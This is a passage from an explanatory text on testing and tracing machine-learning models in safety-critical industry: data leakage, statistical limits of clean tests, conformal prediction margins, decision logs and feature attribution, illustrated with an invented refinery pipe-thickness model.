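Test data must also be independent of the training data. If the training data contains something closely related to a test example, the model can score well by memorising. Data scientists call this leakage, and it has badly distorted research on recognising faulty bearings from their vibration, a common industrial task.

A typical dataset contains long recordings from a small number of bearings. Researchers cut the recordings into short windows and often divide these at random between training and testing. This puts windows from the same run of the same bearing in both sets, so the model can learn to recognise the bearing instead of the fault.

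Earlier studies had found that accuracy drops when researchers keep test bearings out of training, but this also left fewer bearings to train on, which could explain the drop. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, removed that doubt by training each network once and changing only the test set. Their score is the chance that the network ranks a recording with a given fault above one without it, averaged over the fault types, so 50% is guesswork. On data from Paderborn University, they got these averages over 20 ways of splitting the data:

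| What the test data share with the training data | Score from the raw signal | Score from a processed signal |
|---|---|---|
| No bearing in common | 54% | 77% |
| Same bearing, different load or speed | 87% | 88% |
| Same bearing and settings, another run | 99% | 100% |
| Later part of the same run | 99% | 100% |

The network that scored 99% on the raw signal had learned almost nothing that applied to a new bearing. The tests with data leakage also failed to show the advantage of processing the signal, so a company that used them to choose a method could easily choose the worse one.

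The Paderborn effect is unusually large. That dataset has only 17 usable bearings, and the 54% score varied by about 18 percentage points between splits. On University of Ottawa data, the raw-signal score was 87% without leakage, 90% when the test included training bearings at another stage of damage, and nearly 100% on later parts of the same recordings. A few earlier studies apparently kept the Paderborn training and test bearings separate and still reported strong results. One reported 98.3% accuracy, which Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce. All these recordings come from test benches rather than working plants.

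The habit is still common. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 bearing papers from 2025. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one did not specify how it was split. All 18 reported results above 94%.

For the piping model, a random split would put a pipe's 2021 reading in the training data and its 2022 reading, perhaps 0.2 mm lower, in the test data. The right split depends on the intended use. If the refinery wants estimates for pipes that nobody has measured, the developer has to keep all readings from the test pipes out of the training data, and preferably all readings from their units, because neighbouring pipes carry the same fluid. If it wants next year's thickness for pipes with a long record, the model can use each pipe's earlier readings, but the test readings must all be later than the training readings.

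### What a clean test proves

Suppose the refinery measures k independent pipes, chosen at random from the domain, and finds no dangerous error, here an overestimate of more than 1 mm. If the model makes such errors at a true rate p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^k. Testers then rule out every rate that would have made a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the one for which

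(1 − p)^k = 0.05, so k = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. After k clean trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 3/k. Establishing a limit of 1% takes 299 clean trials, and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995, as Tan also calculates.

The 95% describes the test. If the true rate were 1% or more, at most one such test in twenty would come out clean.

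This is the smallest test that can support the claim. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which applies the bound to object detection by laser scanners, points out that any error raises the number of trials needed. For a 1% limit, one error raises it from 299 to 473, and two raise it to 628. Even a model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, will fail 78% of 299-trial tests by making at least one error. A developer who wants a good chance of passing should plan a larger test and decide beforehand how many errors it allows. Adding trials after each disappointing result until the figures look acceptable would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

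The trials also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 299 in about ten seconds, but they show much the same scene, so they count for little more than one trial. Likewise, 299 readings along one pipe mostly test that pipe. *Uncertainty Evaluation* requires enough independent units for each condition. A 1% limit for all 81 combinations of piping conditions would take 24,219 pipes, 299 for each combination, so the refinery has to choose a few groups in which an error would do the most harm.

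The result applies only to the declared population and the tested version of the model. Tan adds that a one-off task has no population to sample from, so this kind of test cannot give it a statistical guarantee.

### The bound applied to safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 sets limits on dangerous failures per use for safety functions that rarely act, such as an emergency shutdown, and per hour for those that act often or continuously. The table lists the upper limit for each safety integrity level and the amount of failure-free testing needed to support it with 95% confidence.

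| Level | Limit per use | Clean uses needed | Limit per hour | Clean running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million hours (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million hours (34,000 years) |

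Testing can support the lower safety integrity levels (SILs) for a shutdown function that acts once a year, if engineers can stage realistic demands. For a function that runs continuously, even SIL 1 is difficult. A hundred identical machines could accumulate the 300,000 hours needed for SIL 1 in about four months, but they would need 34 years for SIL 3. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing when validating software at SIL 4 but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

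In image recognition, for example, ordinary test scores fall far short of these limits. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) puts the error rate of the best classifiers on ImageNet, a standard image collection, at about 1%, even when they are allowed five guesses per image. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 360 billion in 10 million hours, and SIL 3 would allow about one error among them if every error were a dangerous failure.

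A detection error in a single image is usually harmless, because the software waits for several images to agree. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses this to turn a failure limit for a whole system into a requirement on its sign detector. Suppose the detector misses a sign in 10% of images, and the software needs three detections in five images. If the misses are independent, the software overlooks the sign in 0.9% of cases. But if fog hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next four as well, and the figure could be close to 10%.

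### The argument that testing cannot prove very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 made this argument for conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

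Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. For a program from an earlier experiment, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The other shortcut is redundancy, but separately written programs don't necessarily fail independently. If they did, and each of three voting programs were wrong once in a million runs, two would be wrong together about three times in a trillion. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. To show that two versions almost never fail together, engineers would have to test the pair for as long as they would need to test a single very reliable program.

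The one exception is a system that can be tested much faster than it receives inputs in use. If it receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testers can cover the required number of inputs in 1.3 years. This hardly helps with the refinery's piping model, even though the model makes about 3,000 estimates a year and could make millions overnight. Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, which for this model means sending an inspector to measure the wall.

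Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. For someone with no other knowledge, the chance that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability of another 1,000 hours without one is therefore one half. To establish an even chance of running for a billion more hours without a failure, engineers would need a billion hours of failure-free testing.

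Neither argument depends on how the software works inside, so both apply to learned models.

### Evidence from outside the test

Observers usually have other knowledge, such as the developer's good record or the model's success elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini accept such evidence but show that it often adds little. If a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 92%, far short of near-certainty.

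Later work on conservative Bayesian inference makes the contribution of prior evidence explicit. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then assume the worst case consistent with them. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program fails less than once in 10,000 demands and makes no claim about the other 10%. Before any test, the worst-case probability that the program handles the next 1,000 demands without failing is 81%. After 1,000 demands without a failure, that probability rises to 88%, according to a formula in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025). Most of that confidence comes from the prior belief, so a reviewer should first ask how the assessor arrived at the 90%.

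The calculation assumes independent trials, and Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can matter a lot. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when the prior evidence is weak and the trials may be related, a cautious assessor's confidence can eventually fall as clean results accumulate. This happens because the clean results are also consistent with a system that is not quite good enough.

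Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, explained that the limit they had described depends on the system and the evidence, and objected to readers who credited them with a fixed one, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers were correct. They also wanted more attention to the probability that software has no faults at all, which good development practice can support. This probability is of little use for the thickness model, because nobody expects its estimates to be free of error.

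It may be better to require less reliability from the model. Bishop considers this question in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* because testing cannot bound failure rates tightly enough for uses such as aircraft electronics. If a separate safeguard catches most of the model's errors, testers can aim for a looser bound on the model's failure rate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how to divide a safety claim about automated driving into parts and test each separately. The uncertainties add up, so two results at 97.5% confidence support a combined claim at 95%.

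Testing the model and safeguard separately reduces the amount of testing only if engineers can produce realistic model errors on purpose or already have good evidence for a conventional safeguard. In an earlier example, the model was dangerously wrong in 2% of demands and the safeguard missed 1% of those errors, so the combination failed in 0.02% of demands. Testing the combination directly takes about 15,000 clean demands. Tested separately, the model needs 183 clean trials and the safeguard has to catch 368 model errors in a row. If the refinery waits for those errors to occur naturally, it will need about 18,400 demands, more than for the direct test.

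### A margin for each estimate

Most engineering decisions do not need a failure rate of one in a billion. The signing engineer mainly needs to know how far below 8.0 mm the wall could be. Conformal prediction calculates a margin from the model's past errors, and it works with any model. For the piping model it has five steps:

1. The developer keeps 200 pipes out of training.
2. For each of them, it calculates the size of the model's error, ignoring whether the estimate was too high or too low.
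3. It sorts the 200 errors from smallest to largest.
4. For a 95% target, it multiplies 201 by 0.95, rounds 190.95 up to 191 and takes the 191st error. Suppose this is 0.6 mm.
5. For every new pipe, the software reports the estimate plus or minus 0.6 mm.

A prediction of 6.4 mm then becomes a range from 5.8 to 7.0 mm. The range extends below the 6.0 mm minimum, so the refinery inspects the pipe now, even though the pipe would have passed on the estimate alone.

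The number 201 includes the new pipe. If that pipe is like the other 200, its error is equally likely to take any of 201 places in the ranking. In 191 of those places, the error is no larger than the 191st smallest of the original 200 errors, and 191 ÷ 201 is just over 95%. The developer does not have to assume that the errors follow a bell curve or understand how the network works. A poor model gets a wide margin. Here the margin also shows that the model does not meet a claim of "within half a millimetre" at 95%.

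Only overestimates can delay an inspection too long. The developer can therefore rank the errors from the largest underestimate to the largest overestimate and use the 191st to set a lower limit on thickness. The allowed 5% of misses are then all overestimates, so the refinery may want a stricter target.

The 95% is an average over many possible sets of 200 pipes. *PRESCCO* (2026), a paper on prediction intervals in medicine, distinguishes this average from the coverage a researcher gets with a single dataset. For the refinery, about one set of 200 in twenty would give a margin that covers less than roughly 92% of new pipes. Using more held-out pipes reduces this variation.

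### Why the margin can fail on an ageing plant

The method assumes that the old and new pipes are exchangeable, meaning that if the 201 errors were shuffled, no one could tell which belonged to the new pipe. This assumption can fail over time. If the refinery calculates its margin from readings up to 2025 and then buys a more corrosive crude oil, the errors in 2027 will tend to be larger. Pipes also get thinner with age, and the model may have been trained on few thin ones.

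*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) shows how far coverage can fall when the data come from a new source. It tested five models of kidney disease with a 90% coverage target. Coverage was between 80% and 98% on patients from the original dataset, but between 21% and 25% on a demonstration set from another source. A refinery's pipes will probably not change as abruptly, but the method would give no warning if they did.

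Average coverage can also be good even when coverage of the most important pipes is poor. Suppose the refinery has 950 straight pipes and 50 elbows. If the margin covers 931 of the straight pipes and 19 of the elbows, it covers 95% of all the pipes but only 38% of the elbows.

Gao, Perathoner and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing*, found this problem in real production data. The researchers, all Merck Group employees, studied about 1,200 batches of a chemical product made over five years, during which a raw-material vendor moved production to another site. Their model predicted each batch's quality, and they used conformal prediction to add ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time.

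The predictions alone identified only 1.9% of the batches that fell outside the control limits. Also counting a batch as suspect if its range crossed a limit raised this to about 80%, which is still less than the 90% a reader might have expected. Coverage exceeded 90% overall, but it fell below the target for batches near the control limits, especially the upper one, where the model's errors were also largest. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, so readers cannot tell how many good batches a factory would have to hold back to catch that 80%.

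Gao and colleagues also found that process changes reduced coverage and that frequent retraining brought it back towards 90%. However, each retrained version needs testing again.

The piping developer can calculate a separate margin for each important group. For a 95% target, each group needs at least 19 held-out pipes, and with exactly 19 the margin is the largest error among them. With only 12 elbows, the margin would have to be the 13th smallest of 12 errors, so no finite margin exists. This is one more reason for the model to give no estimate for elbows. The developer cannot group pipes by true thickness in advance, because that is what the model is supposed to estimate.

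### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The simplest way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to check them against the operating domain. A rule that rejects pipe elbows catches every elbow labeled correctly in the drawings, and engineers can test it like any other code. These rules miss unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a moderately hot pipe with moderately fast flow and an unusual crude oil.

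A distance check can catch some of those. The software puts temperature, flow and the other inputs on a common scale and measures how far the new pipe's values are from those of the most similar pipes in the training data. It withholds the estimate if the distance exceeds a set limit. Another method trains several networks and flags pipes on which they disagree, but networks that share training data can agree on the same wrong estimate.

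Engineers have to choose the distance limit. If they set it so that the detector rejects 5% of familiar pipes, 3,000 estimates a year would produce 150 false alarms, each of which requires a measurement or an earlier inspection. A looser limit saves money but lets more unfamiliar pipes through.

To measure the miss rate, the developer can remove one kind of pipe from the training data and test whether the detector flags it as unfamiliar. If the developer leaves out every pipe that carried a certain crude oil and the detector flags 40 of 50 such pipes, the measured miss rate is 20%, but with only 50 pipes the true rate could be as high as about 32%. The result applies only to that oil, since the detector might flag all or none of the pipes that carried a different one. A supplier who quotes a single miss rate should therefore say which unfamiliar inputs were tested.

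In the Merck data, a distance check would probably have flagged the first batches after the vendor's move. When Gao and colleagues plotted the measured properties of the batches, those from before and after the move formed two clearly separate clusters. Equipment wear and ageing materials shifted the data much more gradually, so detecting those changes takes monitoring over time.

None of these checks can detect a difference in something that nobody recorded. Gao and colleagues think their model's large errors near the control limits most likely come from a hidden influence missing from its inputs. The unusual steel in the elbow that ruptured in Philadelphia was a similar hidden difference. The refinery can find such pipes only by measuring some that neither the model nor the detector has flagged.

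## Recording the path from data to decision

If a pipe leaks three years after an engineer approved its inspection date, investigators have to establish which version of the model produced the estimate and what the engineer knew when approving it. Nobody is likely to remember, so investigators depend on records.

Yang and colleagues point out that investigators could reconstruct the software's failure in the Tempe crash from the car's stored logs of what it perceived, not from any explanation the system gave at the time.

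After a leak at the invented refinery, investigators would need to answer six questions:

- What data did the model receive?
- Which version ran, and with which settings?
- What did it return, and with what uncertainty?
- What did the engineer see on the screen?
- Who decided, and when?
- What did the refinery then do?

The fourth item is easy to overlook. In the earlier example of the burst elbow, the developer's warning was on page 60 of a manual but not on the engineer's screen. A log of the estimate alone would not have recorded what the screen left out.

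### From the training data to the pipe

Colantonio's encyclopedia entry *Traceability* divides traceability into tracking how developers made a model and monitoring the model in use. An investigator has to connect the two.

| Link | What to record | Tool or format |
|---|---|---|
| Data origin | Who measured which pipe, when and with which gauge | W3C PROV, dataset documentation |
| Training run | Data files, code, settings and random seed | W3C PROV, Git for code, DVC for data |
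| Model version | Hash of the model file, earlier models it came from, test report, known limits | Model card, AI bill of materials in SPDX or CycloneDX |
| Configuration | Error margin, fixed limits, units, software libraries | Settings file in Git, bill of materials |
| Input | The values the model received | Signed log |
| Output | Estimate, margin and warnings | Signed log |
| Human act | What the screen showed, the decision, the reason and the time | Signed log |
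| Plant action | Inspection order, work done, thickness found | Maintenance system, with the same record number |

A hash is a short code that software calculates from the contents of a file. Changing one reading in the file changes the code, so two companies can compare hashes to check that they have the same file.

W3C PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes a history using three kinds of item: entities, such as a file of readings; activities, such as a training run; and agents, such as a data scientist. Links between them record that a run used a certain file and generated a certain model. If the refinery discovers that one ultrasonic gauge read 0.4 mm too high throughout 2022, it can follow the links from the gauge to its readings, then to the models trained on them and the inspection dates based on those models. After a leak, investigators can follow the same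 links back from an inspection date to the readings behind it.

Dataset documents, such as datasheets and Data Cards, and model cards explain in ordinary language what the data are suitable for, which these links do not. For the piping model, the most important line would be that only 12 of the 4,000 training readings came from elbows. But *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, reports that documents people write by hand after development can quickly go out of date. The developer can avoid part of this problem by having the training software count the readings for each pipe shape and write the counts into the document.

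A bill of materials lists a product's components. The main machine-readable formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both have fields for models and datasets. Tools for filling in these fields are still developing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) reports that groups within OWASP, the software-security foundation behind CycloneDX, are exploring open-source tools.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum contents for an AI bill of materials. They include each model's version, producer, hash, known limitations and lineage, and a digital signature from whoever compiled the bill of materials. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, covers the general contents for any software, and the G7 contents add to these. If someone finds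 a serious fault in a software library, the refinery can search its bills of materials for every product that contains it. But a bill of materials describes a product, so it does not record how anyone chose a particular inspection date.

### A record for one pipe

The refinery keeps eight fields for each decision. All the values in this example are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipe and time | P-2217, straight pipe; 9 March 2027, 09:42 |
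| Input | 180 °C; flow 2.1 m/s; crude oil grade B; carbon steel, certificate on file; last ultrasonic reading 8.3 mm on 12 May 2024 |
| Model version | 3.2, hash beginning 7c1e90; test report 14 has the same hash |
| Settings | Minimum thickness 6.0 mm; corrosion rate 0.2 mm a year; 95% margin 0.6 mm; inspection within three years |
| Output | 8.0 mm, range 7.4 to 8.6 mm; inside the operating domain; proposed inspection 9 March 2030 |
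| Screen | Estimate, range, last reading and proposed date; no warnings; screen version 5 |
| Decision | Staff number 0417 approved 9 March 2029 at 10:03; reason: more corrosive crude oil expected in 2028 |
| Plant action | Maintenance order 88140 created at 10:04 for 9 March 2029 |

An investigator can recalculate the proposed date from this. At the lower end of the range, the remaining life is (7.4 − 6.0) ÷ 0.2 = 7 years. Half of that is 3.5 years, which the fixed limit reduces to 3. The engineer then moved the inspection a year earlier.

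The record lists the proposed and approved dates separately, so readers can later tell the software's contribution from the engineer's. Yang and colleagues want the same separation in robot logs, which should contain both the action the learned model proposed and the action that remained after the safety checks.

The record contains no training data, but the hash leads to the model card and from there to the PROV links. When an inspector measures the pipe in 2029, the refinery adds the result under the same record number.

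### Protecting the log

After a leak, someone with access to the database might be tempted to change a date. In a signed log, each entry contains a digital signature and the hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. A person who controls the whole log and its signing keys could still rebuild the chain, so the refinery should send the latest hash to an outside party, such as the integrator, every day. Some prototypes in the review by Nirujan and colleagues use a blockchain for this, but a daily email would probably be enough with so few companies involved.

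A signature cannot show that an entry was correct. If the integrator's software attached the estimate to the wrong pipe, the signed log will still contain that mistake. The systems' clocks also have to agree. If the maintenance system's clock were ten minutes slow, order 88140 would seem to come before the approval.

Each year the refinery produces 3,000 inspection decision records of ten kilobytes each. These take up only 30 megabytes, so the refinery can keep them for as long as the pipes are in service.

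A camera that stops a press is harder to log because, at five megabits a second, it produces nearly 20 terabytes of video a year. If the factory saved only the minute before and after each time the model stops the press, it would have no video of the hands the model missed. It should also save video whenever a light curtain or an emergency button stops the press, and at random moments. Where the EU's logging duties for high-risk AI apply, the factory has to make sure this selection satisfies them.

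### Counting the gaps

Yang and colleagues propose a score for how complete the records are, which auditors calculate on a sample of safety-critical events:

trace completeness = (required fields that are present and pass an integrity check) ÷ (all required fields)

Suppose the refinery samples ten decisions with eight required fields each and finds three entries missing. The score is 77/80, or about 96%. If a fourth entry is present but its signature does not match, it also counts as missing, and the score falls to 95%.

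Yang and colleagues want a score of 100% for the sampled critical events before release. Their formula counts only the fields needed to reconstruct an event, so a perfect record of the temperature cannot make up for a missing model version. If the three gaps are in three different decisions, investigators cannot fully reconstruct 30% of the sample, even though the score is 96%.

Ten complete records are still weak evidence about the others. Even if 26% of all the records had gaps, a random ten would all be complete one time in twenty, by the same calculation as for clean tests. Software can look for missing fields, so the refinery should check all 3,000 records a year instead of a sample. The refinery also has to decide which fields may contain "unknown", or staff could raise the score by typing that into every gap.

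Yang and colleagues also require an incident-replay drill, completed within a time limit chosen beforehand. This is a good requirement because a record can have every field filled in and still be useless. At the refinery, an engineer who had no part in the decision might be given a pipe number and four hours to explain the pipe's inspection date. The engineer retrieves the stored model, runs it on the recorded input and checks that it returns 8.0 mm. The replay could fail because the model needs an old software library that nobody kept, or because the link to the test report leads to a deleted folder. Yang and colleagues treat a failed replay as a reason to block the release, even if the system performs as well as before.

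### Traceable decisions that nobody should have made

Even if every field is complete and the drill succeeds, the records may show that the engineer relied on a test result that did not yet exist. For example, the developer may have finished testing version 3.2 at 15:00 on 9 March, five hours after the engineer approved the date.

Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, calls this missing property justifiability. Provenance is where a thing came from, traceability is how things relate to one another, and justifiability is whether the evidence available at the time supported the next step. Only justifiability can lead to a refusal. The existing formats omit this judgement by design. PROV's rules, for example, impose "no prescriptive requirements on the nature of plans", so a valid PROV record can link an approval to a test that the model failed.

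Azarang sets four conditions for releasing an AI system. For the piping model they would be:

1. The refinery runs the same model file that the developer tested.
2. The settings, and everything else that affects the model's behaviour, are also the same.
3. The test results come from this combination and not from an earlier one.
4. A person with the authority to do so approved this combination after the evidence existed.

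The second condition requires a list of what may differ between the test and the refinery. The list can include the server's name but not the 0.6 mm margin. The maintenance system could then check all four conditions before it books a date, and reject the booking if any condition fails.

In the case that prompted the paper, a software team released an AI system based on fourteen evidence records. The field that should have identified what the evidence described was empty in all fourteen, and none of the team's own checks detected this.

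Azarang then examined the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software or run models. By default, none created a single hash covering the model, its instructions, its tools and its settings. Of the 27 platforms for models and agents, 16 gave most or all of that combination a fixed version number by default. This helps, but a version number is only a label and can be wrong. Azarang worked alone, used AI models to grade the documentation, and studied platforms that deliver software rather than inspection dates, so the exact counts deserve some caution. The argument for the four conditions does not depend on them.

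Azarang acknowledges that the four conditions establish that the right person approved the right version in the right order, but not that the person thought about it. An engineer who approved 3,000 dates in an hour could satisfy all four. Someone who understands corrosion still has to judge whether two years is a sensible interval for pipe P-2217.

### How much testing these methods have had

Many of the 44 studies that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed propose a design or build a prototype, but fewer test it in realistic production or over a long period. The gap is especially wide for traceability. Only two of the studies grouped under traceability covered putting a model into use, and one covered monitoring it afterwards, compared with 11 and 13 of the studies on runtime monitoring. The refinery therefore has little research to rely on when it traces live decisions back to their origins.

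The review also covers what programmers record when nobody requires them to. Zampetti and colleagues analysed 53,925 open-source projects and found that lightweight tools for tracking experiments were much more common than tools for checking models after release. Foalem and colleagues studied 85 projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation, and found that developers mostly logged training results and general performance, and rarely logged performance on subgroups. The equivalent at the refinery would be to log the model's average error but not its error on pipe elbows.

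Findings from open-source projects may not apply to refineries. The reviewers also often disagreed about which papers to include. Their agreement score at the full-text stage was 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so another team might have chosen a rather different set of studies. Hashes and signed logs are well proven in ordinary software, so the main doubt is whether a plant's staff will keep the chain of records complete for years.

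### Hosted models that change or vanish

The refinery can store a copy of the piping model, but it may not be able to store the language model that reads its scanned inspection reports if that model runs on the supplier's servers.

A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. The paper examines nine companies that offer their own models online. All nine had versioned names and five documented a way to stay on a fixed version, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering them was the one in the published safety tests. The supplier can also change the hidden instructions or the content filter around a model. A version name in the integrator's log therefore records only what the supplier says it ran.

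Providers also withdraw models, and the date can differ between services. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Providers can also stop storing the instructions customers give to models. According to Azarang, OpenAI planned to shut down its store of versioned prompts on 30 November 2026, which would leave customers to keep that record themselves.

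One person scored the companies for Abraham and Bucknall's study using public information, and a co-author then audited the evidence. The study also reports that the hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a hash and keeps old versions available, which suggests the problem is avoidable.

The integrator should also check the contract before testing a hosted model, because six of the nine companies had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Written permission would remove any doubt about whether the integrator may compare the model's readings with an inspector's transcriptions, though this is hardly an attempt to build a rival product.

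Even a fixed version of a model may not give the same answer twice. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes a language model choose the most likely next word instead of picking at random, but small calculation differences can still change which word that is. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. A supplier's servers may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they are handling, and this can change whether the model reads a smudged digit on a scan as a 6 or an 8.

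The integrator has to save each answer with the scan and instructions that produced it, because it may never be able to reproduce that answer. Investigators can then see that the model returned 8.1 mm for a scan that reads 6.1 mm. But if the model is no longer available, they cannot test whether a clearer scan would have helped.

### Trade secrets and the engineer's privacy

The developer of the piping model may refuse to share its training data, perhaps because some of the readings came from competing refineries. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tells whoever compiles the bill of materials to enter "unknown" for a version number that the producer withholds, which at least makes the gap visible.

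The developer can also give the refinery a hash of the training data on delivery. If a court or an agreed auditor later obtains the data, they can use the hash to check whether it is the same file. A hash keeps the contents of a large file confidential but not a single thickness reading, because a competitor could hash every value from 0.1 to 20.0 mm in steps of 0.1 mm and find the match within 200 attempts. The hash does not reveal how many elbows the data contain, so the developer still has to disclose such counts.

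The decision log describes the engineer as well as the pipe. In the sample record, 21 minutes passed between the estimate and the approval. Such times could protect an engineer who was given only four minutes per pipe by the refinery. A manager could also use them to rank engineers by speed, which would encourage quick approvals.

The refinery and its workers should agree beforehand on who may see individual times and for what purpose. In Germany, the works council has a legal say in technical systems that can monitor employees' performance. The log can use staff numbers instead of names, with the list matching them kept in a separate file that few people can open.

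Robots may record everyone nearby. For each kind of data, Yang and colleagues suggest limiting both how much a robot collects and what share of it leaves the robot in identifiable form. A limit on the share alone would be easy to get around, because collecting more data lowers the share without protecting anyone.

### Logs that nobody reads

The refinery records 3,000 decisions a year with eight fields each, and nobody has time to read the resulting 24,000 entries. Automatic alarms help only if they are few and staff know how to respond to each one. Leest and colleagues, as summarised by Nirujan and colleagues, found that repeated alarms with no clear response can lead staff to ignore the monitoring or switch it off.

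The refinery could start with three searches, each with a named person who has to respond. The first finds approvals that came before the test report. The second finds units where engineers often overrule the proposed date, since they may have information that the model lacks. The third compares each new ultrasonic reading with the range in the old record.

For pipe P-2217, two years of corrosion at 0.2 mm a year would lower the estimated wall thickness to between 7.0 and 8.2 mm by March 2029. If the inspector measures 6.7 mm, the pipe is still above its minimum and nothing has leaked, but either the estimate was too high or the wall thinned faster than expected. The engineer's note about the new crude oil would be a good place to start looking for the cause.

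## Explanations and human review

If an inspector measures 6.7 mm on a pipe where the model's predicted range started at 7.0 mm, the inspector, the developer, the signing engineer and any later investigator will all want to know why the model was wrong, but they have different decisions to make.

| Reader | Decision | Useful explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What to fix in the model | Which inputs drive the large errors across many pipes | Weeks |
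| Signing engineer | Whether to accept one estimate | The evidence about this pipe, and what would change the date | Minutes |
| Control-room operator | What to do before the plant shuts down | The likely cause, how certain it is and the time left | Seconds to minutes |
| Investigator | What caused a leak | The stored model and inputs, to rerun with changes | Months |

Siemens' *The rise of industrial explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2023) reports similar differences among 36 interviewees. Developers wanted explanations for debugging and testing, while service technicians wanted to know how certain the AI's output was and what had set off an alarm. The interviewees included eleven data scientists but only two service technicians, so the findings about technicians are weak.

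*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a control-room display designed around the order in which people diagnose a fault. The display always shows the most likely fault and whether the plant meets the entry conditions for the matching procedure. The operator can then call up other candidate faults, the variables behind the diagnosis, a check for faulty sensors and the time left before the reactor trips. The paper presents the design but reports no trial with operators.

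### Dividing an estimate among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose the developer makes a small version of the invented piping model with only three inputs: temperature, flow speed and age. It estimates 9.0 mm for a reference pipe, which is fairly cool, slow-flowing and new, and 8.0 mm for the pipe in question, which is hotter, faster-flowing and older. To divide the 1.0 mm difference among the inputs, the developer first runs the model on every combination of the two pipes' input values.

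| Inputs taken from the pipe in question | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 9.0 mm |
| Temperature | 8.8 mm |
| Flow | 8.9 mm |
| Age | 8.7 mm |
| Temperature and flow | 8.4 mm |
| Temperature and age | 8.4 mm |
| Flow and age | 8.6 mm |
| All of them | 8.0 mm |

The effect of temperature depends on what has already changed. On its own it lowers the estimate by 0.2 mm, but if flow and age have changed first it lowers it by 0.6 mm. Shapley's solution is to average over all six orders in which the inputs could change. Temperature comes first in two orders (0.2 mm each), follows only flow in one (0.5 mm), follows only age in one (0.3 mm) and comes last in two (0.6 mm each):

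(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.6) ÷ 6 = 0.40 mm

The same calculation gives 0.35 mm for age and 0.25 mm for flow, and the shares add up to 1.0 mm. For n inputs the general formula is

share of input i = sum over every set S without i of [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where s is the number of inputs in S and v is the model's estimate when those inputs come from the pipe in question. Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions together: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable inputs get equal shares, an input with no effect gets nothing, and the shares for two models added together are the sums of their separate shares. With 20 inputs there are more than a million mixtures, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample.

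### Why attributions disagree or mislead

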